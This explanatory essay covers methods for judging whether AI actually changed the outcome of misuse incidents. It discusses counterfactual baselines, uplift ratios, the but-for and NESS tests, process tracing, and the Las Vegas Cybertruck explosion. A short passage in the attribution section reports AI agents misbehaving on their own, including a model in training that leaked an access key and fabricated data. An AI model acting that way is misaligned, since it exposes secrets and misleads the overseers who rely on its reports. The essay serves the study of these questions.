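# Judging Whether AI Changed the Outcome of a Misuse Incident: Process Tracing and Counterfactual Evidence

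## What does it mean to say that AI changed the outcome of a misuse incident?

People have used AI systems, mostly chatbots and coding agents, to write fraudulent messages, break into computer networks and plan acts of violence. A *misuse incident* is an event in which a person or group used an AI system for a harmful purpose, whether or not harm resulted. The number of recorded AI incidents of all kinds is growing. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, counted more than 1,200 entries in the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection that relies on press reports and covers accidents as well as misuse. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) shows an overall rise in monthly media reports of AI incidents up to August 2026, using data from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states.

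An entry in a collection of misuse incidents leaves open whether the AI changed the outcome. A burglar may bring a crowbar to a house and find the door unlocked. The police are right to record the crowbar, even though it played no part in getting the burglar inside. For any one misuse incident, an analyst can ask whether the AI similarly made no difference to the outcome.

### Four claims that reports run together

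People who write up misuse incidents often slide between four claims:

1. The actor used an AI system.
2. The actor acted on what the system produced.
3. The output helped some step of the plan succeed.
4. Without the AI, the outcome would have been different.

None of these implies the one below it. Someone can question a chatbot and ignore the answer. Someone can act on the answer and find that the code does not run, so an accomplice has to rewrite it. And the code can run even though the attacker already had another tool that did the same job.

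Only the fourth is a claim of *causal uplift in an incident*, meaning the difference AI made to the outcome of one incident rather than its average effect over many people. AI use that did not change the outcome is *incidental use*. The difference can also hurt the actor, since a chatbot's wrong answer may ruin a plan that would otherwise have worked.

It is easy to find published accounts that go from saying AI was used to saying it had an effect, without showing the link. The OECD runs a monitor that classifies news stories as AI "incidents" or "hazards" and attaches a machine-written reason. In the entry OECD's *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Surge as Adversaries Exploit and Target AI Systems* (2026), the reason starts with attackers using AI to exploit weaknesses quickly, moves to the claim that such actions "can lead to harm", and ends with harm that has already happened. It doesn't address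 what the attackers would have achieved without AI. The monitor exists to classify news, though, and its definition of an incident may not require that comparison.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, drew a similar inference in June 2026 after analysing 832 accounts it had banned. Its first conclusion was that malicious actors use AI in ways that make them "more dangerous", and specifically that they use it in the later, more complex stages of their operations. The finding about later stages supports the claim that AI made these people more dangerous only if they would have done worse at those stages without it, and that needs separate evidence.

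Hoffmann applies a stricter standard. Her framework traces the "chain of harm", the series of events between an AI system's deployment and the harm, and counts a case as AI harm only if the system's behaviour is directly linked to the harm. This excludes cases where AI was present but had no direct link to the harm. Incidental use can still qualify, because the actor may have been able to replace the AI's contribution quickly by other means.

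### What counts as the outcome

"Outcome" can mean whether the event happened at all, when it happened, how many victims it had, how severe the harm was, which target the actor hit, or how likely the actor was to be caught. AI may change one of these without changing the others.

In a hypothetical case, a fraudster has a stolen list of forty small firms and plans to send each a false invoice for €900, just under the amount that requires a second signature. In March, a chatbot writes the letters in one evening, and eleven firms pay. Without the chatbot, the fraudster would have adapted letters from an earlier fraud, which had worked about as well, and would have finished in April.

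| Aspect of the outcome | Effect of the AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the fraud happened | None | The fraudster had the list, the plan and usable old letters |
| When | A month earlier | Adapting the old letters takes weeks |
| How many victims | Probably none | The old letters had fooled a similar share of readers |
| How severe | None | The signature limit fixed the sum |
| Which targets | None | The stolen list fixed them |
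| Chance of being caught | Lower | Police had the old letters on file and could have connected the two frauds |

"AI made a difference" and "AI made no difference" are both defensible descriptions of this fraud until someone specifies which row they mean. A difference in one row can also cause a difference in another, as when timing determines whether the fraud succeeds. If the forty firms had learned of the theft at the end of March and warned their staff, a month's delay would have meant no victims at all.

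Sophos, which sells defences against cyberattacks, describes a similar real case in its *AI Security Report 2026* (2026). One operator had AI agents build and refine nearly 80 software modules, and later used the results to deploy ransomware and steal data. Sophos says that the techniques were not new, but that the agents reduced weeks of manual work to days. The faster preparation doesn't establish whether the ransomware attack would have happened anyway, some weeks later, without the agents.

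*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) splits the risk from each type of cyberattack into the number of actors, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. It uses these to derive "efficacy uplift" (a better chance of success), "volume uplift" (more attacks) and "target uplift" (larger and better-defended victims). Not all of this applies to a single incident. One break-in can't show that the number of actors has risen, although a break-in by someone who would never have tried without AI adds one to that number.

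Murray and colleagues' models estimated uplift in seven of nine scenarios, and none of the four factors was the main one across them. The estimates came from experts and from language models standing in for experts, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact values for decisions. Still, if the pattern is even roughly right, an analyst who checks one aspect of the outcome and finds no effect cannot assume that the others are unaffected.

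### Uplift, baselines and rival explanations

*Uplift* is the improvement in what an actor achieves with AI over what the same actor would achieve without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define a harmful version, the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow, and they measure it as a ratio:

U = (performance of the person with AI) / (performance of the person alone)

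A ratio of 1 means that the AI added nothing, and a ratio of 5 means that people did five times as well with it. If people would have scored zero without the AI, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny.

This ratio describes an actor's ability, while an incident is one use of that ability against one target on one day. Someone whose skills AI has multiplied by five may attack a company with a password so obvious that the extra skill makes no difference. A small uplift can still change the outcome if the attack would otherwise have narrowly failed. If the ratio is infinite, the actor had no ability to do the thing without AI, so if they did it, AI was necessary. But it is hard to show that their ability without AI was really zero.

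Any such comparison needs a *counterfactual baseline*, the stated alternative to which the analyst compares the incident. The baseline might be a world without AI, or one in which the same AI refused to answer. Murray and colleagues use a baseline of negligible or no AI use, while Vaccaro and colleagues use a person without AI who still has web search and other ordinary tools. The choice of baseline can change the verdict. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that reports on red-teaming, the practice of trying to elicit harmful output from a model, rarely include any baseline.

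A *rival explanation* is an account of the outcome in which AI made no difference, or affected it in a different way. For the invoice fraud, the obvious rival is that the scheme succeeded because of the stolen list and the signature limit, and that any passable letter would have worked.

### Why the usual sources leave the question open

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence on cyberattacks for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They found strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers use AI, but were uncertain whether this has increased the overall scale and severity of attacks. Most of what is known about attackers' use of AI comes from incident reports and threat intelligence (the findings that security companies and AI developers publish about attackers), which "rarely allow for confident attribution" of effects to AI. Attacks might rise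 because of AI assistance or for an unrelated reason, and better detection alone would increase the number recorded.

They think it very likely that AI contributed to the increase in phishing and deepfakes, because these tasks are clearly within AI's abilities and several sources report real use. This evidence reasonably supports a claim about the trend, but only weakly supports a claim about a single victim. They rate AI's contribution to the theft of data and credentials as limited and probably secondary, yet add that some attackers would be unlikely to launch their attacks without it. These two judgements are compatible, because AI can be a minor factor in the total and still be the deciding factor in a particular case.

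Bengio and colleagues cover evidence published before December 2025, and AI systems have become far more capable since. Their point about what the sources can support does not depend on how capable any one model is, but it concerns trends and needs some adjusting for single cases. Better detection can inflate a yearly count, but it cannot explain why a particular fraud worked. That fraud may have worked because of the attacker's own skill, a helpful accomplice or a careless victim.

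Research on generative AI and the information environment has a similar gap. Lai, Nimmo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 86 articles and reports on the harms of generative AI and found that only nine claimed to measure any impact, all through one-off laboratory studies. They also ran a workshop for investigators and researchers, and the resulting questions separate detecting AI use, which comes first, from measuring what changed, which requires a baseline and some way to account for other influences.

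### Process tracing

*Process tracing* is a method for testing rival explanations of a single case against evidence about the steps that led to the outcome. Andrew Bennett and Jeffrey Checkel write that the term began in cognitive psychology, where it meant examining the intermediate steps of a mental process (quoted on BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods). Political scientists then adopted it for case studies. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) credits Alexander George and Bennett with the leading role in developing the method, and defines it as the systematic examination of "diagnostic evidence" in light of the investigator's questions and hypotheses.

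Political scientists needed a method like this because many of the events they study happen only once. One of Collier's examples is Nina Tannenwald's work on why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in the crises after the Second World War. Tannenwald argued that horror at their first use had become a taboo. She had only one Cold War to study, so she searched official documents, memoirs and biographies for signs that the taboo existed and shaped decisions, and compared the taboo with other explanations.

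Collier's running example is the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse trainer is found dead. The suspects are the hypotheses and the clues are the evidence. Holmes rules out the human suspects one by one and concludes that the horse killed the trainer with a kick to the head. Some clues can nearly eliminate an explanation while others barely affect it, and process tracing uses this difference to sort evidence into four kinds of test.

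Process tracing suits misuse incidents because each one happens once, and nobody can rerun it with the chatbot switched off. A randomised trial can estimate how much AI helps people on average, but the actor in a particular incident may be far from average. Investigators often have a sequence of events to examine (messages, drafts, purchases, failed attempts), and each explanation of the outcome predicts something about that sequence. If the invoice fraudster had usable old letters, for example, they should be on a disk somewhere. *Process tracing*, a briefing from TASO, a British centre for evidence on higher education, describes the method as combining existing generalisations with observations from within the case. Here the generalisation would be how well such letters usually work, and the observation would be the file and its date.

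Collier acknowledges that in process tracing it can be unclear which test a piece of evidence belongs to, important variables may be missing, and probabilistic relationships are harder to handle than in quantitative research. The last problem matters here because whether a given employee pays a false invoice depends partly on luck.

### Who did it, and who is to blame

Security analysts use "attribution" to mean working out who carried out an attack, while Bengio and colleagues use it to mean tracing an effect to a cause. Investigators can be much more confident about one than the other, and *Deviant Machines* (2026) grades them separately. It covers AI agents that misbehaved on their own, which is not misuse, but the same distinction applies to misuse. For one incident, in which an OpenAI model in training leaked an access key and fabricated data, its table lists high confidence about who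 acted and low confidence about why. In July 2026, Anthropic described other incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had stated that they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that this reasoning was biased, which changed the explanation but not the answer to who had acted.

Blaming an AI system for an outcome is also different from judging that it changed the outcome. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports an experiment in which British and American participants read a fictional story about a person and an AI system hacking bank accounts together. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 for causality and for blame, and also rated how likely the losses would have been without that party's contribution. In the version closest to ordinary misuse,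 the person orders the hacking and the AI carries it out. Participants blamed the person far more than the AI (86.7 against 47.4) and judged the person more of a cause (82 against 62.2), but their ratings of how likely the losses would have been without each party did not differ significantly.

So people can think the outcome depended about equally on both parties and still put most of the blame on one. These are intuitions about a story whose facts everyone knew, and they aren't evidence of how often AI makes a difference. But an analyst who strongly feels that the fraudster is the guilty party could mistake that feeling for a finding that the AI was incidental. The analyst could also make the reverse mistake, treating a developer's carelessness with safeguards as evidence that the AI changed the outcome when the carelessness made no difference.

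### Who needs the verdict, and what a mistake costs

Developers need to judge whether AI changed an outcome because they have made promises in these terms. Vaccaro and colleagues quote OpenAI's commitment to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with biological threats, and a similar one from Anthropic about models that "significantly help" people deploy weapons of mass destruction. A developer that wrongly dismisses an incident as incidental use leaves a working method of causing harm available, while one that wrongly blames its model may tighten safeguards that did not matter. Bengio and colleagues point out that in cybersecurity, overly aggressive refusals also hamper defenders.

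Regulators face the same two errors on a larger scale. If they act early, they may entrench rules that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they leave people exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Lai and colleagues add that without measurement nobody can tell an over-hyped threat from an under-recognised one. Officials who respond to incidents have even less time. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tests its rules for raising an international alarm against ten cases. In one, nobody had confirmed that AI played any part, and the accused already knew some toxicology. In another, the AI was a possible means of detection but was not part of the causal chain.

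This question is close to one that courts must answer to establish liability. Carro and Lagnado write that a defendant is liable only if they were the factual or "but-for" cause of the injury, meaning that it would not have happened without them. A court that gets this wrong either makes a company pay for harm that would have happened anyway or leaves a victim uncompensated.

Risk modellers need verdicts on whether AI changed the outcome of incidents as data for estimating uplift. If they treat every incident involving AI as caused by it, their estimates will be too high, as will any safety threshold calculated from them, but counting only proven cases makes the estimates too low. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) recommends a widely accessible database of correlations between AI misuse and malicious cyber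 activity. This would make it much easier to establish who used what and when, though correlation alone cannot distinguish uplift from incidental use.

Whether it is worse to miss a real effect or to report a false one depends on who is asking. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in studies of harmful uplift a missed effect is worse than a false alarm, because the model might be one that pushes someone past a catastrophic threshold. That argument is persuasive for biological weapons but much less so for false invoices. A civil court, by contrast, usually starts from the position that the defendant did not cause the harm, and the claimant has to prove otherwise.

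## What would have happened without the AI?

Nobody can rerun an incident without the AI, so an analyst can only argue for an answer. Philosophers call a statement of the form "if c had not occurred, e would not have occurred" a *counterfactual*. Historians have used such statements since Herodotus, who held that Persia would have conquered Greece if the Athenians had lost at Salamis, and they still disagree about which ones to believe. Much of that debate applies to misuse incidents.

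### Counterfactual dependence

David Lewis, an American philosopher, gave the best-known counterfactual account of causation in 1973. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), he ordered possible worlds by how closely they resemble the actual one. Suppose someone claims that a fraud would have failed if a chatbot had not answered the fraudster's question. The claim is true if some world where the chatbot did not answer and the fraud failed is closer to ours than any world where it did not answer and the fraud succeeded. The fraud then *causally depends* on the answer.

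Lewis held the past fixed until just before the point of change. If a man asked a chatbot about his planned crime, the counterfactual keeps his plan and his determination the same up to the moment when he would have typed the question, and only what follows may differ. Lewis ruled out "backtracking", which here would mean arguing that if the man had never asked, he must have been less serious about his plan, and so would have dropped it and committed no crime.

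In his later version, which allows for luck, Lewis says that e depends on c if the chance of e would have been much lower without c. In his example, a bomb goes off if a counter registers enough random clicks, and a dial sets how many it takes. Someone turns the dial to require fewer clicks, and the bomb goes off. Turning the dial counts as a cause even though the bomb might have gone off anyway. Analysts need this version for most misuse incidents, because most plans can fail for reasons unrelated to the actor's preparation. Lewis gave no figure for "much lower", so an analyst has to choose one and defend it.

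### What makes a counterfactual credible

Fearon (1991) argued in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* that when experiments are impossible, there are only two ways to support a causal claim. One is to compare real cases with and without the supposed cause. The other is to imagine the case at hand without it, and to support the imagined version with general principles and facts about the case. The second way is sometimes easy, as when we conclude that a gunshot through the heart caused a death without comparing it with other cases.

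Fearon's harder example is the claim that a "cult of the offensive", the widespread belief in 1914 that whoever attacked first would win, helped cause the First World War. Stephen Van Evera argued that leaders who understood the strength of defence would have felt less pressure to mobilise first, so the July crisis would probably have stayed small. Scott Sagan replied that countries with purely defensive armies could not have protected their allies, and that this might have caused other wars. Fearon concluded that the real issue is *cotenability*, the philosopher Nelson Goodman's term for whether the imagined change can coexist with everything else the argument assumes.

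Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin turned such concerns into six criteria in a 1996 book, since reissued as Tetlock and Belkin (2020). The first is to be clear about what changes and what the change is supposed to affect. In *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, Virmajoki (2020) illustrates this by asking what he would have eaten if there had been no oatmeal in his kitchen. If his children had finished it, he would have had bread. If he had not been shopping, there would probably have been no bread either. "No chatbot" is ambiguous in the same way. The service might have been down that evening, the developer might have banned the account, or language models might never have been invented, and the actor's options would differ in each case.

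Tetlock and Belkin also ask that a counterfactual change as little of history as possible. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, gives Al Gore's victory in the 2000 US presidential election as a good example, since a few disputed ballots in Florida would have produced it. A democratic Soviet Union in 1945 is a bad example because whatever had made it democratic would have changed much else too. By this standard, a chatbot refusing one question is a much better counterfactual than a world without AI.

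The imagined history must also fit the known facts. Levy extends this requirement from the starting point to everything that follows, so people in the altered world keep the beliefs, skills and resources they really had. If a fraudster reads only Portuguese, an analyst cannot assume that he would have learned the trick from an English-language forum.

A counterfactual should also be cotenable, meaning that its assumptions are consistent with one another. Levy's example of a failure is the economic historian Robert Fogel's claim that the American economy would have managed almost as well without railways, partly because canals would have expanded and the motor car would have arrived earlier. Jon Elster objected that a country able to build cars could have built railways. An analyst makes the same mistake by removing all AI from the world and then assuming that the actor would have used today's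 search engines, which rely on AI.

The remaining criteria concern the generalisations that connect the change to its effect. These should agree with established theory and statistics and have consequences that can be checked elsewhere. One such generalisation is "A person like this would have found it on the web in an hour", which people often assert without having observed anyone try.

Anyone who says that AI caused an outcome, or that it didn't, is making a counterfactual claim. *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (2000) argues that factual and counterfactual arguments differ only in degree, since both rest on their assumptions, their logic and their fit with the evidence. Historians have long objected to counterfactuals. E. H. Carr called them "parlour games", and Levy concedes that people construct "counterfactuals of convenience" to support what they already believe. This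 is a danger with misuse incidents because a developer would like to hear that the attacker would have succeeded anyway, and a campaigner for regulation would like to hear the opposite. Levy recommends writing out the rival counterfactuals and testing them against each other, in combination with process tracing.

He also describes hindsight bias, people's tendency to think an outcome was always likely once they know it happened. After a successful attack, the claim that the attacker would have done it anyway may therefore seem more plausible than it would have the day before.

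### Four baselines

Suppose the owner of a failing company plans to get a bank loan with forged accounts. He asks a chatbot what convincing accounts look like, and the bank lends him the money. An analyst could choose among at least four counterfactual baselines.

Removing all AI, which is probably what most people think of first, would change far more than the owner's access to a chatbot. The bank would also lose any AI it uses to detect fraud, which might help the owner more than losing the chatbot hurts him. A more manageable version takes AI away from the owner alone, for the length of his plan. This makes him similar to the person with ordinary web search in Vaccaro and colleagues' ratio, and it suits the question of how much AI helped him.

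A developer asking whether its own model mattered may prefer a baseline in which that model is absent but competitors' models from the time are available. This comparison shows how much difference the developer's model made, but it provides little evidence about the effect of AI as a whole.

If the model refuses, the owner knows he was turned down. He may worry that someone has noticed, rephrase the question, or go to another chatbot. A refusal is the natural baseline for judging a safeguard, because the safeguard controls only whether the model answers.

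Finally, the model might have given a worse answer, as an older version would have, or a version that its developer had limited to general remarks. This baseline fits the question of whether an improvement in the model mattered. A poor answer can leave the owner worse off than no answer, because he may trust it and stop looking.

In all four, the actor may turn to another source of help. Levy calls an event that returns history to its original course a "redirecting" counterfactual. Historians often cite the 1965 Vietcong attack on the US base at Pleiku as a reason for the American escalation in Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, then national security adviser, doubted that it mattered so much: "Pleikus are like streetcars; if you miss one, another will come along shortly." Another source of help could likewise return a misuse incident to its original course, so the analyst has to estimate both how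 likely the actor was to turn to one and how well it would have worked.

### What substitution does to the numbers

The actor's chance of success without the AI is the average chance of success across everything the actor might have done instead, weighted by how likely the actor was to do each thing.

Say that the owner's plan had a 0.60 chance of success with the chatbot. Without any AI, he searches the web with probability 0.7, and then succeeds 0.4 of the time. With probability 0.1 he finds an accomplice, a bookkeeper, and then succeeds half the time. With probability 0.2 he gives up. So:

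(0.7 × 0.4) + (0.1 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0) = 0.28 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.33

AI raised his chance by 27 percentage points. If he had lacked only this model and used another chatbot that gave him a 0.58 chance, the difference would have been 2 points. The table adds invented figures for the other two baselines.

| Baseline | What the owner does instead | Chance of success | Difference made by the actual answer |
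|---|---|---|---|
| No AI for this actor | Searches the web (0.7), finds a bookkeeper (0.1) or gives up (0.2) | 0.33 | 27 points |
| This model absent | Uses another chatbot | 0.58 | 2 points |
| The model refuses | Rephrases and gets the full answer (0.3), uses another chatbot (0.5), searches the web (0.1) or gives up (0.1) | 0.51 | 9 points |
| The model answers less well | Relies on the poor answer and succeeds 0.3 of the time (0.5), or notices and uses another chatbot (0.5) | 0.44 | 16 points |

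With these figures, a poor answer hinders the owner more than a refusal does, because a refusal sends him elsewhere at once, while a poor answer may keep him from looking. Other figures could reverse the order. Whatever the exact figures, claims like "AI raised the chance by 27 points" and "this model raised it by 2" can both be true of the same fraud, because they use different baselines. Readers can learn very little from either number if the report doesn't state its baseline.

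The 2-point difference assumes that the owner would certainly have used the other chatbot, which is an assumption that usually gets too little scrutiny. He may never have heard of it, or it may have required a payment card in his own name. If there was only an even chance that he would have used it, and he would otherwise have gone without AI, his chance of success is halfway between 0.58 and 0.33, or about 0.46, and the difference rises to roughly 14 points. The difference also depends on the share of actors who give up. A man so desperate that he would have gone to the web instead of giving up has a 0.41 chance without AI, which reduces the 27-point difference to 19.

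The baseline that removes only one model has another problem. Suppose five companies offer chatbots of about the same quality. Each can truthfully say that its own product added at most 2 points, because the owner would have used one of the others. But if all five were removed, he would lose 27 points. A regulator who assessed only one company at a time would miss this combined effect and conclude that none of the models mattered.

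These differences describe the owner's prospects before he tried. Once he has succeeded, the chance that his success depended on the AI is a separate quantity, called the probability of necessity, and estimating it requires further assumptions.

### Where the but-for test fails

The courts' but-for test is the simple version of this counterfactual analysis. It works well when there is one route to the outcome, but it can give strange results when there are two.

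*Overdetermination* occurs when an outcome has two or more causes, each enough on its own to produce it. The usual example is several assassins shooting a victim at the same moment. The victim would still have died if any one assassin had not fired, so by the but-for test no assassin caused the death. The same applies if the company owner reads a chatbot's answer and a web page on the same evening and each tells him everything he needs, because the fraud would still succeed with only one of them.

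In *preemption*, one cause acts before a backup can. For example, two assassins aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second, seeing this, lowers his gun. Most people have no doubt that the first assassin caused the death, but under the but-for test he did not, because the second would have fired if he hadn't. Chatbot incidents are probably more often cases of preemption than of overdetermination. The owner gets his answer from the chatbot and never opens the search engine, which he would have used if the chatbot hadn't helped.

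One possible solution is to describe the outcome more precisely. In a well-known example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later, so the bottle's breaking when it did depended on her throw. Lewis did not adopt this approach generally because it counts far too many things as causes. If a man eats dinner before drinking poison, and the food slows the poison, the dinner becomes a cause of his death. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett gave a similar example, in which December rain delays a forest fire from January to February. People agree that the rain caused the delay but not that it caused the fire.

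That refusal is a good model for writing up an incident in which AI only saved the attacker time. An analyst who defines the outcome in enough detail can find an effect of AI in almost any incident, because some detail of timing or wording will always depend on the AI.

### NESS and actual causation

Legal scholars answer differently. In *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), Wright proposed that a cause is a *necessary element of a sufficient set*, or NESS. The analyst looks for a set of conditions that were actually present and were together enough to produce the outcome, then asks whether the set would still be enough without the factor in question. If not, the factor is a cause, even if another set would also have produced the outcome. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* traces the idea to the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré and the philosopher J.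 L. Mackie.

When the owner reads both the chatbot's answer and the web page, one set of conditions consists of his plan, his forging skills, a bank that doesn't check closely, and the chatbot's answer. Without the answer, the rest of this set is not enough, so the chatbot is a cause. A second set has the web page in place of the answer, so the page is also a cause. In the preemption case, he never opened the search engine, so reading the page can't belong to any set of conditions that were actually present, and only the chatbot is a cause.

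The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl reach similar verdicts by another route. Their account of *actual causation* represents a case as a set of variables, with equations that say how each depends on the others. For the preemption case, three variables are enough:

- C = 1 if the chatbot answers
- S = 1 if the owner reads the web page, which he does only if C = 0
- K = 1 if he learns what he needs, which happens if C = 1 or S = 1

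In reality, the chatbot answered (C = 1), he did not read the page (S = 0), and he learned what he needed (K = 1). If C is changed to 0, the equations make S equal 1, so K stays at 1 and, by the but-for test, the chatbot's answer made no difference. Halpern and Pearl allow the analyst to hold some variables at their actual values. If S is held at 0 and C is changed to 0, K becomes 0, so the chatbot's answer was an actual cause of his learning what he needed.

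If he read both, what counts as the cause depends on the version of their account. In the earlier versions, the chatbot and the page are each a cause. In the version Halpern published in 2015, the two together are the cause, and each is only part of it.

NESS has done well among academics. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, described Wright's work as the most successful and influential in its area. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, reports that scholars generally accept NESS and that courts that know of it increasingly do too. Wright and Puppe (2024), in *Causation*, find that but-for reasoning still dominates philosophy, law and economics, and argue that NESS should replace it. But Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, warns that looser tests, including one built on sets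 of causes, may lead courts to find causation where a defendant's conduct was neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm. The debate is also unsettled in philosophy, where Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that even sophisticated counterfactual accounts get some standard cases wrong.

The choice between these theories matters less for judging uplift than it seems. NESS and actual causation identify what produced the outcome, but to find causal uplift, the analyst must let the substitute operate. Holding S at 0 removes the substitute by assuming that an owner who would have searched the web doesn't. A chatbot can therefore be a cause of a fraud by both accounts but still incidental if the fraud would have gone the same way without it. A court deciding a lawsuit against a developer might reasonably care whether the chatbot was a cause, but a risk modeller estimating uplift needs to know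 whether the outcome would have been different without it. The but-for comparison, with its baseline stated, is still the right tool for that.

### "The information was publicly available"

Developers and commentators often argue that an AI made no difference because the actor could have found the same information elsewhere. An explosion in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025 illustrates how much this substitution argument can establish.

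Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Green Beret, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel just before the vehicle exploded. MPR News' *Man who exploded Cybertruck in Las Vegas used ChatGPT in planning* reports that seven people had minor injuries and that the hotel suffered virtually no damage. About a week later, police disclosed that Livelsberger had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and the legality of fireworks. Sheriff Kevin McMahill called the use of generative AI a "game-changer" and said this was the first case he knew of on American soil in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a particular device. At the time, officials were unsure what had set off the explosion.

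The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that ChatGPT "responded with information already publicly available on the internet". Andrew Maynard, who studies new technologies at Arizona State University, agreed that Livelsberger could have found all of it elsewhere, but said he would worry if a chatbot had supplied hard-to-get information about a biological weapon. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought the concern was overblown.

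Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the answers Livelsberger got seemed to be just the kind a model should refuse to give. David Gunkel, a philosopher of technology, compared the worry to older ones about public libraries, but noted that a search engine would have left Livelsberger to sort through results and read documents. Lazzaro (2025) made the related point in *Two misuses of popular AI tools spark the question* that friction, the effort it takes to get something, can be a useful barrier.

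These people were partly answering different questions. Pierson's complaint is about whether the safeguards worked, and it would hold even if the chatbot's answers had changed nothing. Maynard's point is that public information could have substituted for those answers. Gunkel and Lazzaro identify the gap in this argument, which is that the information being publicly available doesn't establish what this particular man would have done without the chatbot. For public information to replace a chatbot's answer, the actor has to look for it, find it, understand it, trust it enough to act on it, and do all this in time.

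An actor can fail at any of the steps needed to use public information. Suppose the information is on the web, and he has a 0.9 chance of looking for it, 0.8 of finding it, 0.8 of understanding it, 0.9 of trusting it and 0.9 of doing all this before his deadline, each given that the earlier steps succeeded. His chance of using it is the product, about 0.47, so he would more likely than not have gone without it even though it was public. For a skilled and patient actor with a 0.98 chance at every step, the product is about 0.90, and the argument that he would have used the information anyway is nearly right. Using a chatbot's answer involves most of the same steps, since the actor must understand and trust that too.

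Livelsberger looks more like the second actor. *Incident 886*, in the AI Incident Database, dates his questions to 27 December, five days before the explosion. He was an experienced soldier, though press accounts of the briefing don't establish how much he knew about the materials he used, and his asking suggests there were gaps in his knowledge. Some of his questions were about what he could legally buy, which a web search can usually answer. The chatbot was faster. When a reporter put the same 22 questions to ChatGPT, it answered 21 of them in detail in under eight minutes. But he had five days, so saving some hours of reading mattered little unless he would have lost interest in that time, and nothing in the police's account suggests that he would have.

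The reporter's test also can't show what answers Livelsberger himself received. A few days after the briefing, Lazzaro noted that the public knew Livelsberger's questions but not the chatbot's answers. OpenAI said the answers had included warnings.

Availability doesn't prove the AI irrelevant, but anyone who claims the AI made a difference still needs evidence. That could be, for instance, an answer that changed what he bought or did, together with some reason to think he would not have done the same without it. The database's editors use a but-for standard to decide which incidents to include, and they wrote that this one "may raise questions" under it because ChatGPT's role appeared secondary. They listed it anyway, as one of the first prominent cases of its kind.

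Their doubt looks right, given what was public in January 2025. That evidence better supports the view that the chatbot was incidental and the explosion would have happened without it. There is much less evidence on whether the chatbot affected the explosion's size, its timing or his choice of materials. To settle those questions, someone would have to compare the chatbot's answers with his purchases in date order.

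## How do process-tracing tests show whether AI was a cause?

Comparing a chatbot's answers with a man's purchases in date order is a small example of process tracing. If he bought something the day before he asked about it, the answer can't have prompted the purchase. If he bought it the day after, the answer may have prompted it, or he may have planned to buy it all along. So the comparison can rule out the answer as a cause, but can add only a little support for it. Van Evera (1997), in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science*, named the tests that political scientists use to distinguish how strongly a piece of evidence can support or weaken an explanation.

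### Certainty and uniqueness

The tests depend on two properties of evidence. *Certainty* is how likely an analyst is to find the evidence if the explanation is true. *Uniqueness* is how unlikely the evidence would be if the explanation were false.

Take the company owner who asked a chatbot what convincing accounts look like, forged some and got his bank loan. Suppose the police have his laptop, his chat history and the bank's file. An analyst wants to test the explanation that the chatbot's answer got him the loan and that the bank would otherwise have refused it.

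Certainty determines what the analyst can conclude from missing evidence. If the chatbot's answer got him the loan, he must have read it before he sent the accounts, so evidence that he first opened the chatbot a week later rules out that explanation. He could have used the answer without telling his brother, so the brother's ignorance of it is only weak evidence against the explanation.

Uniqueness determines what the analyst can conclude from evidence that does turn up. Suppose the chatbot told him to include a note that the law abolished years ago, and the forged accounts include it. Few people would make that mistake unprompted, so he probably copied it from the chatbot. A paid chatbot subscription is much weaker evidence, because many honest business owners have one.

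Evidence can have one property without the other, which gives four tests:

| | Low uniqueness: likely enough even if the explanation is false | High uniqueness: very unlikely if the explanation is false |
|---|---|---|
| Low certainty: may be missing even if the explanation is true | Straw in the wind. Passing supports the explanation slightly. Failing weakens it slightly. | Smoking gun. Passing confirms the explanation. Failing weakens it somewhat. |
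| High certainty: must be there if the explanation is true | Hoop. Passing keeps the explanation alive. Failing eliminates it. | Doubly decisive. Passing confirms the explanation and eliminates its rivals. Failing eliminates it. |

Bennett (2010), in *Process Tracing and Causal Inference*, sorts the tests by whether passing is necessary or sufficient for accepting an explanation. Passing a hoop test is necessary, and passing a smoking-gun test is sufficient. Collier uses this version but warns against applying the categories rigidly, because a test's category can depend on the analyst's assumptions and the exact wording of the hypothesis. In a 2019 addendum, Collier recommends later work that treats necessity and sufficiency as matters of degree, which makes it possible to weigh evidence numerically.

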